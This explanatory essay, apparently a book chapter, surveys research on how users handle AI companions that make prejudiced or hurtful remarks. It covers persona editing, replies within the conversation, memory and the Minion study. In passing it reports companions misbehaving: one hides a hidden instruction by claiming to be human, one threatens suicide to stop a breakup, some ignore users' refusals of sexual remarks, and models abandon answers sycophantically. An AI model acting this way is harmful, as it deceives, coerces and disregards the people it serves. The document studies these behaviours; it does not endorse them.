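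The sample was small, young and well educated, and Day was designed to be unusually pushy. Knowing that researchers were watching probably also made people think harder about who was in control. The study therefore can't show how many companion users sense an agenda, though it shows how little of a hidden instruction people can work out from conversation alone.

Users who write a companion's instructions themselves can still sense a will behind what it does. Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions, nine of them for romance. One had set a timer to activate her companion while she was away. On one occasion it looked up a school she had once mentioned regretting not attending, and she was moved. She knew that she had programmed the timer, but "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment". She was right that the activity was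 chosen at that moment, because she had left the choice to the model, but this doesn't show that the model wanted anything. A user can likewise know which line of a persona produced an insult and still feel that her companion meant it.

### Tracing one remark

One of Fan and colleagues' interviewees talked to a character from Chinese history who kept insisting on patriarchal rules for women. The interviewee disliked this but found it almost justified within the character's world, and wasn't sure whether to teach an ancient man about gender equality.

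Suppose a user tells such a character, who plays her husband, that she has accepted a job in another city, and he answers that a wife must obey. The cosplayer theory is the obvious guess, but there are others. She may have been playing a submissive wife for weeks, the app may have recorded that she likes traditional men, or the model may write most husbands this way.

She can narrow it down by changing one thing at a time and sending the same message after each change:

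1. She opens a new chat with the same character and leaves everything else alone. If the remark stops, something in the old chat was contributing to it.
2. If it continues, she turns memory off and opens another new chat. If it stops now, the cause was probably a stored note.
3. If it still continues, she keeps memory off, deletes any line in the persona about women or tradition, and starts again. She needs a fresh chat here too, because, as one interviewee warned, a companion may go on imitating its earlier remarks after an edit.
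4. Finally, she keeps his personality but moves him to the present day. If a modern husband also demands obedience, the likeliest sources left are the weights and the company's instructions.

She should send the message several times at each step, because a model can answer the same message differently. If the character makes the remark in three replies out of ten, three replies in a row will omit it about a third of the time, even when nothing has changed.

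Even if she is careful, she can't be sure where the remark came from. If the persona and a stored note would each produce it alone, removing only one won't stop the remark, so the one she removed will seem to have no effect. She can instead remove them one after the other without restoring either, but then whichever she removes last will seem to be the only cause. The app may also have no way to turn memory off, or the company may update the model partway through her test.

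The fourth step is ambiguous even when it works. If the remark disappears when the husband is changed to a modern man, the historical setting triggered it. But the persona may have specified only a dynasty and an occupation, in which case the model supplied the rule about wives from its training. Editing the persona would still help, although the cosplayer theory would explain only part of the remark.

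If the remark still appears after all four steps, she can't tell whether it comes from the model's weights or the hidden instructions. Trying the same persona on another company's app doesn't help much, because that changes both.

A character's explanation of a remark is not reliable evidence of where the remark came from, because the explanation is produced from the same sources. When the character Day mentioned eating leftover pizza, a participant asked how an AI could do that. Day, whose hidden instructions were to present itself as human, answered that it wasn't an AI.

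## Responding within the conversation

Once a user has some idea where a remark came from, the quickest thing she can try is replying to it. She doesn't have to change any settings or alter the history of the relationship. Her message and the companion's answer also become part of the context, so they affect later replies.

Fan and colleagues describe four ways their interviewees replied to discriminatory remarks: reasoning, gentle persuasion, anger, and messages outside the story. Xiao and colleagues later added four more from research on how people settle disputes: concrete proposals, appeals to shared interests, appeals to rules, and threats. Most users mix several of these, often within one quarrel.

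### Reasoning and gentle persuasion

Reasoning means explaining why the remark is wrong, as in "Women have their own careers and dreams". Eleven of the 20 interviewees did this, often as a parent or teacher would. One of them said the lesson usually lasts a long time if the user is patient. Reasoning has the advantage of specifying exactly what the user objects to and giving the character something to agree with.

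A companion that concedes after a user's careful argument might also have conceded after a bare objection. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how easily models abandon their answers to factual questions. Asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of the answers, although the question contains no information. When the user asserted something false, 15–34% changed.

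A good argument can also fail. Ma and colleagues quote a Character.AI user who was playing a suspect under interrogation. The suspect took a DNA test that proved their innocence, but the interrogator remained suspicious.

Users who try gentle persuasion appeal to the companion's supposed feelings and to their own. One interviewee wrote, "I know you feel wronged, but you can't talk like that". The six interviewees who compared companions to mirrors favoured this approach. It suits users who are fond of their companions and want to avoid a confrontation, and it fills the context with the kind of language they want the companion to use.

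But a gentle reply can fail to convey the objection. The sample lines that Xiao and colleagues used for this approach include "I'm sorry" and "Can you please not leave me?", in which the insulted person apologises or pleads.

Fan and colleagues' interviewees generally thought that reasoning and gentle persuasion improved a companion's behaviour more in the long run than regenerating its replies did. Nobody checked this by following the companions over time.

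### Anger and threats

An angry user might reply, "Can't you talk to me properly? Why start with insults?" One interviewee argued with a companion for an hour, and two others argued for several hours without success. One of these two had called the companion a male chauvinist and told it not to look down on people, and ended up "mentally and physically exhausted". Another interviewee lost their temper and got the companion to change its response, but still felt indignant afterwards.

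Fan and colleagues list seven people who used anger, but these last three aren't among them, so the true number must be higher. All three are listed as favouring gentleness, so people who prefer a calm approach evidently can still lose their tempers.

Anger makes it clear that the user isn't enjoying the conversation. It is also less risky than anger at a friend, because the companion won't bear a grudge or tell anyone. But fiction is full of couples shouting at each other, so a model may well respond to an angry message by continuing the fight. On some apps, the fight also costs money. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had dated an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. One woman's AI boyfriend would block her during arguments, and she used up her free messages for the day winning him back, after which she had to pay.

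Users can also threaten a companion with consequences, as in "If you don't change your attitude, I might make some decisions you won't like." One participant in Xiao and colleagues' study regularly threatened to break up with or divorce AI boyfriends and husbands, because such characters usually try to save the relationship. Once the character backed down, she became affectionate and they made up.

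The same eagerness to save the relationship can also lead a companion to threaten suicide. Another of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees had a companion that told her not to wear a dress to a party because it would attract attention. When she could no longer stand his possessiveness and told him she wanted to break up, he answered, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She meant it, but her message would have looked much the same if she had been bluffing. Another user had based the character on a mentally ill man from a book she didn't know. The exchange left her afraid to try another AI relationship.

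### Proposals, shared interests and rules

A proposal suggests what to do next. One participant in Xiao and colleagues' study was arguing with an AI mother who put too much pressure on her child to study, and persuaded the character by asking whether they could work out a reasonable schedule. Another liked templates such as "Could we try...?" A proposal gives the character a way to back down without losing face, and gives the model an obvious next step to write. However, proposals usually offer something in return. That is fine for a study schedule, but a user whose companion has called her worthless has no reason to compromise.

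Users can appeal to shared interests by asking what lies behind the remark or pointing to something both sides want, for example by saying "I want to understand why you feel this way." This works best when the character has a sympathetic motive, such as worry. If he is simply a snob, asking for his reasons encourages him to elaborate on his snobbery.

Appeals to rules cite a norm or an earlier agreement. In one role-play, an AI character mocked the mother of the participant's character. The participant demanded an apology and got a wavering answer. She then asked whether he had forgotten the family rules about respecting others, and he apologised. She had probably invented the rules. A model will often follow a rule it has never seen, but it can also fail to follow one that it and the user did agree on, once the agreement has dropped out of the context.

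Companions often fail to follow even the simplest rule, that no means no. Namvarpour and colleagues found that Replika ignored many users' refusals, and recent users of other apps report similar problems. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees told her companion to stop making sexual remarks during dinner. The companion apologized and then did it again. Another interviewee argued with her companion about the same problem, and it replied that sexuality was part of its nature.

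### Stepping outside the story

An out-of-character message, often marked "OOC", addresses the model playing the character. One of Fan and colleagues' interviewees wrote in brackets, "Please don't repeat such discriminatory statements, let's get back to the storyline". This removes the main ambiguity of an angry in-character reply, which is whether the user or the user's character is upset.

Responding within the conversation often works immediately. In a role-play from Xiao and colleagues' study, a participant bumped into a man played by the companion, and he called her blind. They argued until she sent an out-of-character message saying the conversation was getting too violent and disrespectful. The companion replied in brackets that it could change its tone, and the man then apologised when she asked him to.

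Objecting to a companion's behaviour may not change it for long. One interviewee complained that only "the AI behind the character" apologises, while the character stays as biased as before. That fits how companions work, since the persona is still in the context when the story resumes. The objection also spoils the immersion. A Character.AI user quoted by Ma and colleagues gets round this by telling the bot to stop, then deleting the request once the bot has complied.

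Some personas are written to ignore such a message. *RoleFUZZER* (2026) tests how well models stick to a role, and one of its sample roles is a villain who must mock attempts at friendship and never acknowledge out-of-character instructions. Showing sympathy counts as a violation. A model that played this villain perfectly would ignore a distressed user's bracketed plea. The role was written for a test, but anyone who publishes a character could include similar rules.

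When users give a hint, they stay inside the story and narrate the change they want. One interviewee told the companion that it shouldn't say such things and added, "The AI companion looks confused but seems to begin realizing its mistake." The model then has to continue a story in which the companion is already relenting. That makes hints powerful, but a companion that follows one has mainly shown that it follows the user's narration.

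Participants in Xiao and colleagues' study found other ways to use the story. One wrote that six months or a year had passed, to give a conservative parent time to accept a child's coming out. Another, told to kneel by a princess, announced that someone of their position could report standing up. The princess agreed immediately, but she was making an exception for this visitor and presumably still expected everyone else to kneel.

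Hints can also backfire. One participant, confronting a character about her prejudice against Asians, added that the bystanders disagreed with the character. The character called them traitors and demanded an apology, and the model soon began repeating fragments of sentences.

### The Minion study

To watch people use these replies, Xiao and colleagues built Minion, a Chrome extension that works on Character.AI and Talkie. When a user clicks its help button, Minion picks four of the eight approaches at random and sends the character's description and the conversation so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which drafts one reply for each approach. The user sees the drafts in random order, without labels, and can choose one or write her own.

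Twenty-two people aged 19 to 38 used Minion for a week. Twelve were women, six were men and four were nonbinary. All had used both apps before, though half did so only once a week. The researchers wrote 40 characters based on the complaints they had collected, giving each an introduction and opening lines that set up a conflict. Universalism, power and conformity got six scenarios each. Hedonism, self-direction, security and tradition got four each, and the other three values got two each.

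After a half-hour tutorial, participants did one or two tasks a day, or more if they liked, and earned $2 per task. Each task was a conversation with one of the characters, and it ended when the participant considered the conflict resolved or gave up. The researchers suggested four criteria for "resolved":

- The companion changes its behaviour to fit the participant's values.
- It apologises for what it said.
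- It expresses respect for the participant's values.
- The participant doesn't have to change their own values to accommodate it.

Participants completed 274 tasks and judged 258 of them resolved. In ten of the other 16, the character wouldn't change. Five of these characters despised the poor and two were racist. Another was a parent who couldn't accept an LGBTQ+ son, one thought a woman's degree was a waste of money, and one refused to let his partner go out in the clothes she had chosen.

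In three more tasks, the model's output broke down during a heated argument, as it did with the supposed traitors. In another two, the app blocked the companion's replies for violating its guidelines while the participants were still trying to resolve the conflict. The last task failed because the participant chose to leave. Her character had admitted to cheating, and she saw "no point in staying with someone like this". Leaving seems a good way to end the conflict, but it didn't meet the criteria.

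Tasks took 23.5 turns on average, with a range of 3 to 81. Xiao and colleagues count a message and its reply as two turns, so participants wrote an average of about 12 messages per task. Participants said they often had to restate a boundary several times before the companion acknowledged it, and found this tiring. One said that emotional engagement with an AI had exhausted her in the past and that a tool like Minion would have helped.

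Winning could also feel odd. The same participant thought she came across as manipulative, unlike in her real relationships. Another borrowed so many of Minion's phrases that it sometimes felt as if "two AIs are having a conversation".

### What people chose

Participants used Minion's drafts 919 times, or a little over three times per task. If they had used all eight kinds equally, they would have used each about 115 times.

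| Kind of reply | Times used | Share | Difference from equal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 198 | 21.5% | +83 |
| Proposal | 177 | 19.3% | +62 |
| Shared interests | 136 | 14.8% | +21 |
| Gentle persuasion | 118 | 12.8% | +3 |
| Rules | 114 | 12.4% | −1 |
| Anger | 73 | 7.9% | −42 |
| Threat | 62 | 6.7% | −53 |
| Out-of-character message | 41 | 4.5% | −74 |

The first four kinds, which are the softer ones, together account for 68% of the uses. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that people treat such conflicts as something to work through, much as they would with a partner.

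They also warn that the counts aren't adjusted for how often each kind was offered. This probably matters little, because with 919 random menus of four, each kind would appear about 460 times, and that number would rarely vary by chance by more than 30. If every menu led to a choice, participants chose reasoning about 43% of the time when it was offered and out-of-character messages about 9%, compared with the 25% expected for each if they chose at random.

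There are better reasons not to read the table as a list of what people prefer. Participants were choosing between sentences, so a badly worded draft would lose even if they liked the approach. GPT-4o had eight sample out-of-character messages to imitate, most of which don't object to anything. One is "Sorry, my bad" and another is a question about whether the other player is enjoying the role-play. Someone who wanted to tell the companion to stop insulting her may often have found no suitable out-of-character draft.

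The table also covers only a minority of the messages participants sent. They sent about 3,200, at roughly 12 per task, and Minion drafted fewer than 30% of them. Since few people need help to express anger, participants may have written the angry messages themselves and used Minion when they wanted to be diplomatic.

The mix depends on the scenarios and on a few very active users. Participants tended to be harsher toward an arrogant rich man than toward a mother or girlfriend, so different characters would have produced different counts. One man accounted for 61 of the 919 uses.

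The study can't show which kind of reply works best, because participants tended to use anger and threats in conflicts over discrimination and broken norms, and softer replies in conflicts over hobbies and pleasures. If anger failed more often, that could be because people used it in harder conflicts.

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison. They had one model try to change another's position on moral dilemmas and safety questions over ten rounds. Neither model had a persona. The persuader relied on information, values, social norms, empathy or the views of prominent people.

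The method of persuasion made much less difference than the model. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 61–73% of cases, depending on the method, while OpenAI's smaller GPT-OSS-120B did so in 23–24%. For a user deciding whether to reason or plead with a companion, that choice may therefore matter less than which model the companion runs on, although both models date from 2025 and a companion with a persona may respond differently.

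### Why 258 out of 274 is not a success rate

The 258 resolved tasks make up 94% of the total. Xiao and colleagues say explicitly that this figure doesn't measure effectiveness, so it doesn't show that people can talk a companion out of nearly anything.

Participants judged their own success right after the conversation, so nobody knows whether the character would have said the same thing the next day. They were also working towards a goal the researchers had given them. Two of the four criteria were an apology and an expression of respect, which a sycophantic model readily produces on request. Because nobody did the tasks without Minion, the study can't show how much Minion contributed.

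The conflicts were also unlike the ones people complain about. The participants had just met these characters and knew that a quarrel was coming. A user whose companion of six months suddenly insults her is hurt, didn't plan to spend the evening arguing, and has much more to lose. Fan and colleagues' interviewees were experienced users dealing with their own companions, and some of them failed after hours of trying.

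### The short skirt

Xiao and colleagues illustrate Minion with the example of Amy, a user whose AI boyfriend, Alex, tells her that girls shouldn't dress so provocatively. Amy believes women should decide for themselves what to wear, and the researchers classify the conflict under self-direction. Amy tells Alex that there is nothing wrong with wanting to look pretty. Alex replies angrily and accuses her of trying to make him jealous.

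Amy clicks the help button and chooses a draft that proposes a compromise. She acknowledges that Alex cares about her and offers to "dress a bit more conservatively" while keeping her own style. Alex softens and says she has a point, but asks what would happen if someone took advantage of her. Over several more turns, Amy writes some replies herself and uses Minion's words for others. Alex finally says, "Fine, wear what you want. I respect your opinion, but please stay safe."

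This is a success by the first and third criteria because Alex has dropped his objection and says he respects Amy's opinion. The lines that Xiao and colleagues quote contain no apology. The fourth criterion complicates the verdict, because Amy thought her clothes were her own business, but the draft she sent offered to change them to suit Alex.

In the draft, she bargains for Alex's approval, and his last line keeps the idea that her clothes put her in danger. Both problems remain even though she arguably compromised on her behaviour but not her values, and Alex didn't hold her to the offer.

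Minion had no way to avoid this, because GPT-4o received the character's description, the conversation and an approach to imitate, but nothing about which points Amy wasn't willing to give up. Compromise is sensible in most disputes, but here a user who is upset and struggling to find words could easily send a compromise proposal without noticing what it concedes. A message like "I'm not asking for permission" would have stated her position better, though it might have taken longer to get Alex to agree.

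### Why some conflicts were harder to settle

Xiao and colleagues report that participants found conflicts over universalism and tradition especially hard, and those over stimulation and hedonism easier. One participant's two worst cases were a rich man who despised the poor and a thug who despised Asians. Both kept repeating stereotypes, so the participant couldn't reason with them. By contrast, a participant playing the mother of a boy obsessed with video games offered him rewards for studying, and he gave in quite easily.

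Xiao and colleagues explain the difference with a distinction from research on human conflict. In a dispute over interests, the two sides can trade. The boy gets some time for games in return for doing some homework, and neither he nor his mother gives up a principle. In a dispute over morals, a concession affects a person's identity. Someone who thinks Asians are inferior and someone who is Asian can't settle their dispute with a similar trade. The participants weren't willing to compromise, and under the fourth criterion they weren't supposed to.

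That explains the users' side well. It is less convincing for the companions, because nothing in the study suggests that a model playing a thug has an identity to protect rather than just a persona. The researchers wrote these characters to cause the conflict, and the model still had the thug's description each time it replied. Xiao and colleagues accept that this is part of the reason.

But they had scripted all 40 characters, including the easy ones, so scripting alone can't explain why only some held out. The content of the scripts could explain it if the disputed trait mattered more to some characters than to others. A boy who agrees to play fewer video games is still the same boy, but a racist thug who renounces racism has lost most of what the script gave him. A model trained to stay in character would then resist the thug's change more, even if moral questions were no harder for it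 than any others.

The results from Geng and colleagues lend this some support. Without a persona, GPT-5 often changed its stated position on moral dilemmas and safety questions, so a moral subject alone doesn't stop a model from changing its position. The evidence is indirect because the study used dilemmas on which models disagree, which are very different from bigotry, and didn't test matters of taste for comparison.

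The failures in the Minion study don't correspond neatly to the values either. Xiao and colleagues don't report which value each failed task belonged to. However, five of the ten stubborn characters despised the poor, and the researchers had classified a complaint about class contempt under power. Another, a man who wouldn't let his partner go out in the clothes she had chosen, closely resembles Alex, whose case they classified under self-direction. If they labelled the failed tasks the same way, six of the ten fall under values with a personal focus, the half of Schwartz's list that was supposed to be easier.

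One participant gave short skirts as an example of an easy conflict, but another gave up on a character who shouted about what she wore. Both conflicts concern the same value, but the second character had what the researchers call a strong desire for control. The value at stake may predict a character's stubbornness less well than how much of the character's description is about contempt or control.

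Conflicts over universalism or tradition were also "hard" only relative to the others. If participants spread their tasks evenly over the scenarios, about 68 of the 274 tasks concerned these two values. Even if all 16 failures were among those 68, participants resolved about three-quarters of these conflicts to their own satisfaction.

A cleaner test would compare pairs of characters who are equally devoted to something, such as a man described only by his contempt for the poor and another described only by his love of horror films. If the first man still held out longer, the moral subject would be making a difference. If both held out equally long, the persona would be the more likely cause, and a user would do better to edit the character's description than to look for a better argument.

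## Changing a companion's settings, history and memory

When talking to a companion doesn't fix a problem, users can change the text the model works from. They can replace a single reply, delete a week of conversation or rewrite the character. The more a tool changes the companion, the more it tends to disturb the relationship, and some of Fan and colleagues' interviewees left the settings alone for that reason.

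| Tool | What it changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerating | The latest reply, which the model writes again | For that reply only |
| Rewriting | The latest reply, which the user edits herself | While the edited reply stays in the context |
| Deleting back | Everything after a message the user chooses | The messages don't come back, but the remark may |
| Editing the persona | The character's description, opening lines or sample dialogue | Until the next edit, though the effect can fade in a long chat |
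| Standing instructions | Text that the app adds to every conversation | Until the user changes them, with the same fading |
| Memory documents | Records of the user and the relationship that go back into later chats | Until someone deletes them or the app stops retrieving them |

### Regenerating and rewriting a reply

Regenerating a reply is the mildest of these tools. It works well when a bad reply is a fluke, but it doesn't fix any deeper cause. If a character insults the user in nine replies out of ten, the user has about a 41% chance of getting at least one polite reply in five tries. If she stops there, the problem will seem solved.

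Six of Fan and colleagues' interviewees regenerated or rewrote replies. One would regenerate a reply several times because, they said, "you must allow the AI to correct its mistakes", but was disappointed if the replies were still discriminatory.

Rewriting goes further because the user writes the companion's line herself. Some interviewees made their companion say "I'm sorry, I know I was wrong". The model then treats the line as something the character said and tends to continue in the same spirit. One interviewee saw this as giving the companion a good example to imitate. A Character.AI user quoted by Ma and colleagues also believed that editing one reply brings the next "closer in that direction".

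But an edited line is only one part of the context that shapes a bot's replies. Another Character.AI user kept having to change "she" when bots referred to them, because most of the good bots of a certain character came from fans who wrote her into romances with women. Each edit corrected one pronoun, but the persona still led the bot to use "she" in later replies.

### Deleting back to an earlier point

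Most companion apps let a user return to an earlier message and continue from there, which removes an offending remark and everything after it. If she goes back far enough, she also removes whatever led up to the remark. Deletion is therefore a good remedy for a quarrel in which each hostile message makes the next more likely.

Deleting back does not change a persona or a trained habit. Six interviewees had deleted back after a discriminatory remark, and one said the companion's personality sometimes improved afterwards. Another found that the effect was temporary and that "it won't be long before it says something very unpleasant again", and expected to give up on the companion one day out of exhaustion, despite the good memories. A third thought deleting had little effect unless the user also taught the companion something, because otherwise she would soon have to delete again.

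Deleting a companion's history can feel like a serious loss. One heavy user, who typically spent about three months with a companion, didn't mind starting a new conversation with GPT-4, but said that erasing a companion's chat would destroy the happy memories and the bond they had worked to build. The woman who had held a virtual wedding said, "Backtracking means deleting memories," and asked whether anyone would make a boyfriend forget several months together because of something he said in anger. Fan and colleagues list both of them among the six who had used the tool.

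The grief makes sense because a companion draws on its shared history with the user. A role-play user in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) said it felt as though the character "really experienced those stories with me". In one scene, the character silently put the user's hand in his pocket, repeating a gesture from earlier in their story. If the user had deleted the earlier scene, the gesture would not have repeated anything in their history, and the model might never have written it.

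Users can also be hurt when they lose the history by accident. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 of the top-ranked posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum about romantic companions. One member was having a deep conversation with a companion called Lior when a glitch deleted nearly all of it, and the member wrote, "He has no memory left."

A user who decides to delete part of a chat can lose less by first copying the passages she cares about, then going back only as far as needed to remove the quarrel. If the remark behind the quarrel came from the persona, she would also need to edit the persona before continuing, or the problem may return even though she has lost the memories.

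### Editing the persona

Eight interviewees changed a character's personality, backstory or sample dialogue. One would first check whether the description itself invited the character's prejudice, then rewrite the character as someone such as an independent woman or a gentleman. Another added lines about respecting women and being polite, and found that the character became less likely to make discriminatory remarks.

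Character.AI users often call this kind of work "training". Ma and colleagues found 1,441 posts, about 6% of their collection, on getting a bot to portray a character accurately. The researchers sorted the posts with a language model after checking its classifications on a sample. One user writes a paragraph about each bot's personality and abilities, within a 500-character limit, and reports that this always works. Another strongly favours sample dialogue. Others pay attention to their own writing, because a bot soon starts giving one-sentence answers if the user does.

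Sample dialogue needs care when a user is trying to resolve a clash of values, because the examples also convey traits the user didn't mean to include. The user who recommended the technique had given a bot real quotations from the man it was playing, which made the bot "kind of a menace". Someone who copies a romantic hero's most charming lines may also copy his habit of giving orders.

Even a clear description may only partly work. One user specified an hourglass figure with a tummy, got a bot that said she "has curves", and counted this as a win. People can accept that kind of approximation in a physical description, but it is harder to accept in a character's values, for example when a character told not to despise the poor pities them instead.

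A persona edit works best in a new conversation, or after the user has deleted the chat back to a point before the problem began, because earlier messages can undermine the new persona.

### Making "be respectful" specific

Suppose that Amy, whose AI boyfriend Alex objected to her short skirt, adds "be respectful" to his description. This may help a little, but it doesn't tell the model what respect requires. A man who thinks that respectable women cover up could tell her to change her clothes and believe that he was showing respect. She could write this instead:

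> Alex believes that Amy decides for herself what to wear and where to go. If she is going out in a short skirt and he is worried, he says so once and asks how she is getting home. He can sulk, tease her or dislike the skirt, but he never tells her to change and never makes his affection depend on what she wears.

The opening sentence states the value, self-direction in Schwartz's terms. It settles whose decision this is and is general enough to apply to situations Amy hasn't thought of, such as a haircut or a weekend away with friends.

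The sentence about the skirt is an example of what the value means in the kind of scene that went wrong. It also gives Alex a way to act when he is worried. If Amy only forbade him to comment, the model would have to generate some other behavior for a worried boyfriend, which she might like no better.

The last sentence rules out the two things Amy won't accept, even during an argument. It also says what Alex may still do, because a model that already tends to flatter could easily respond to a list of prohibitions by playing a boyfriend with no opinions.

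Amy then has to look for lines that contradict the new ones. If the description still calls Alex possessive, or a sample exchange has him demanding to know where she has been, the model will have conflicting instructions. The whole passage is a little over 300 characters, so it would fit even within the 500-character limit.

Nobody seems to have tested this three-part form against a simple instruction like "be respectful". The case for it rests on how models use their context and on the experience of users who found that detailed descriptions and examples work. The interviewee who added lines about politeness and respect for women did see some improvement, so a vague instruction may be worth trying before writing a more detailed one.

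### Tone, a character's views and the companion's own answers

The kind of change Amy wants also matters. If she changes only Alex's tone, for instance by asking him to be gentle, he may still suggest something longer while stroking her hair. That is enough if she minded the shouting more than the opinion.

The description above changes the views of a fictional character. Within the story, Alex now thinks her clothes are her own business. The change suits a boyfriend character, but it would ruin a villain whose awful opinions are the point of the scene.

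Neither edit determines what the companion *endorses when it speaks for itself*. If Amy stepped out of the story and asked whether women who wear short skirts are partly to blame if someone harasses them, the answer would depend much more on the model's training and the company's instructions than on either edit. A model can play a respectful Alex and still answer that question badly, or play a bigot and condemn bigotry when out of character. This may hardly matter to someone who uses a companion mainly for stories, but it matters a great deal to someone who asks it for advice about her life.

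With general-purpose chatbots, it can be hard to tell whether the chatbot or the companion character is speaking. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI described a companion as having to choose, in every interaction, between being Claude and being Aiden, "my husband who is AI". A woman whom Lee and colleagues interviewed regarded Claude itself as her companion, with no separate character, so she couldn't dismiss an offensive remark as part of a role and had no character description to edit.

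A model's answers can also vary with the subject, even when it has no assigned persona. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked activity inside such models during simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their usual assistant character when they helped with coding or writing, but moved away from it in conversations about emotional troubles or the nature of AI, which people often discuss with their companions. So a companion may answer a question differently in a factual exchange than in a long, intimate conversation.

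### Standing instructions

People who use a general-purpose chatbot as a companion often have no character page to edit, so they write *standing instructions* (called custom instructions in ChatGPT), which the app adds to each conversation.

Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *I wanted it to feel more personal*, asked 169 people in the US and UK why they had customised a chatbot in some lasting way. Their answers, collected between November 2025 and April 2026, fell under seven motives, and most people had several:

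| Motive | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| More useful practical help | 83% |
| Emotional support or companionship | 40% |
| Trust and reliability | 24% |
| More pushback | 19% |
| A chosen degree of human likeness | 14% |
| Creativity or playfulness | 14% |
| An extension of oneself | 10% |

Most participants mainly wanted help with work and other practical tasks, so this is only partly a study of companions. It still shows that not everyone customises a chatbot to be warmer and more agreeable. One participant wanted a chatbot that would be "harsh on me when I wasn't getting all my tasks done". Some people who chose a degree of human likeness made their chatbot colder, and one said this left them feeling more in control.

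The pushback group also found that instructions did not always work. One participant who tried to stop a chatbot from agreeing with everything found it "quite resistant to my instructions", as one would expect if the flattery comes from training. About 70% of the participants had revised their original settings, which suggests that first attempts often fail.

Several participants trusted their chatbot more after customising it, and one credited it with "accuracy rates of over 90 percent". Skjuve and colleagues didn't test whether any of the chatbots had become more accurate. They warn of *pseudo-autonomy*, in which customisation makes people feel in control of a system even though the company still determines its most important behaviour. The warning is plausible, but the survey can't show how far people's sense of control exceeded their real control, because the researchers never observed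 the chatbots' behaviour.

Standing instructions apply from the start of every conversation, but their influence can weaken as it goes on. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds, and more recent research with similar results. This may be because the instructions make up less and less of the text the model processes. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) likewise found that in long dialogues, models behaved less like their assigned persona and more like their default. If Amy's instructions are holding back something the model learned in training, it is therefore most likely to reappear late in a long chat. Starting a new chat restores the instructions' full influence.

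About 87 of the r/MyBoyfriendIsAI posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues analysed dealt with the constant feedback that keeps a ChatGPT companion from drifting out of character. One member advised, "When it drifts, say so. When it lands, affirm it," and believed that the companion learns if people do this often enough. Within a conversation, the feedback does add fresh examples of what the user wants.

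Another member recommended asking the companion to describe its own style in detail, saving the description, and putting it in the custom instructions whenever the style slips. The member called this the companion's "voice DNA" and said it keeps the companion's feel intact across different models. The model drafts this persona, which can be a very good record of how the companion talks but may leave out what it should never say. A note that Alex is teasing, warm and fond of short sentences would also fit an Alex who teases Amy about her weight, so she would need to add the values herself.

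### Steering a long relationship

*Steering* means deliberately creating, keeping or restoring a companion's character. *Large Language Lovers* is the most detailed study of how people do this. Between October and December 2025, Lee and colleagues collected 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. They also surveyed 43 people who had been close to a chatbot for at least two months, and interviewed 13.

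The survey drew 502 responses, but the researchers discarded most of them as spam or low quality. Of the 43 people left, 79% were women and 93% had used ChatGPT for the relationship. Their relationships had lasted ten months on average, and only 23% had started using AI with a relationship in mind. Their average satisfaction score was 18 out of 21. Most came from online communities for people with AI companions, so the study provides little evidence about people who gave up on theirs.

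Some participants wrote instructions for their companions at the start, and one modelled a companion on a television character. Others preferred to talk and see what personality emerged, though several of them knew that the companion was partly mirroring them. Participants often combined the two approaches. A few wrote instructions only after a personality had appeared, and one had the companion write them.

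When a companion behaved hurtfully or out of character, participants set boundaries by asking in conversation and by adding to the instructions. One man said his companion had proposed many of these boundaries. Survey respondents also used written guidelines and requests in conversation more often, and were more reluctant to edit memories or delete conversations. Most stayed on one platform.

Lee and colleagues sorted the respondents into three rough groups. One was open to steering and did it directly. Another had mixed feelings and preferred indirect methods or moving the companion elsewhere. The third steered very little. The researchers caution that, with only 43 respondents, the groups may not apply to companion users in general.

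Respondents said they had the most influence on the relationship, followed by the companion and then the company. The difference between respondents and the company was clear, but the difference between the companion and the company was small enough to be due to chance.

### Keeping and pruning memories

Many participants also kept *memory documents*, which recorded milestones, conversations and facts about both partners. They stored these on the chatbot's platform or in outside programs such as Google Docs. The documents served as keepsakes and let users bring the relationship's history into a new conversation. One woman had saved her companion's description of who he was, "in case I need to remind him".

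Fan and colleagues don't list memory documents among their interviewees' strategies, so there is little evidence on how well these documents work against prejudice. They have an obvious appeal for a user who can't bear to delete a chat, because she can copy the good parts into a new one and leave out the insult.

Participants regularly deleted entries because memory space is limited and old entries go out of date. A participant in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) complained that a companion "relied too heavily on what I said in the onboarding session" and treated occasional activities as habits. The paper recommends letting users see and edit each memory, mark events as finished, and tell their own statements apart from the system's interpretations. Until apps do this, users can record what happened and when, instead of a general preference. For example,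 an entry that reads "In March, Amy enjoyed a story with a jealous boyfriend" would mislead a companion less in June than "Amy likes jealous men".

What a user records about a quarrel also affects later conversations. If Amy saves a full account of the argument about her skirt, she puts Alex's objections back into every conversation where that memory is retrieved. She would probably do better to save only the outcome, that her clothes are her decision.

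Participants often had the AI help prune their records, and for some it was the main organiser. This saves a lot of work, but the model's edits then determine how the relationship is recorded. Users who delegate this work would benefit from at least reading the edited records, especially the sentences about themselves.

Editing the persona doesn't necessarily update the memory either. Feng and colleagues found that the code of the companion Miru stores a block called "persona", which records how the relationship develops and is separate from the character's configured identity. On a system like this, Amy could rewrite Alex's description without removing a stored note that he gets upset when she goes out. Another program, N.E.K.O, has the model keep the history of corrections when it summarises a chat, which should make a user's objection more likely to be preserved.

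### When the model changes

All this text can outlast the model it was written for. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and replaced GPT-4o, the model behind many of these companions. Lee and colleagues measured the emotional tone of the forum's posts with a word list. The tone had been growing more positive before the release and grew more negative afterwards. About a third of the discussions that they could sort by topic were about model changes or technical advice. (The protests are a separate matter from the repairs.)

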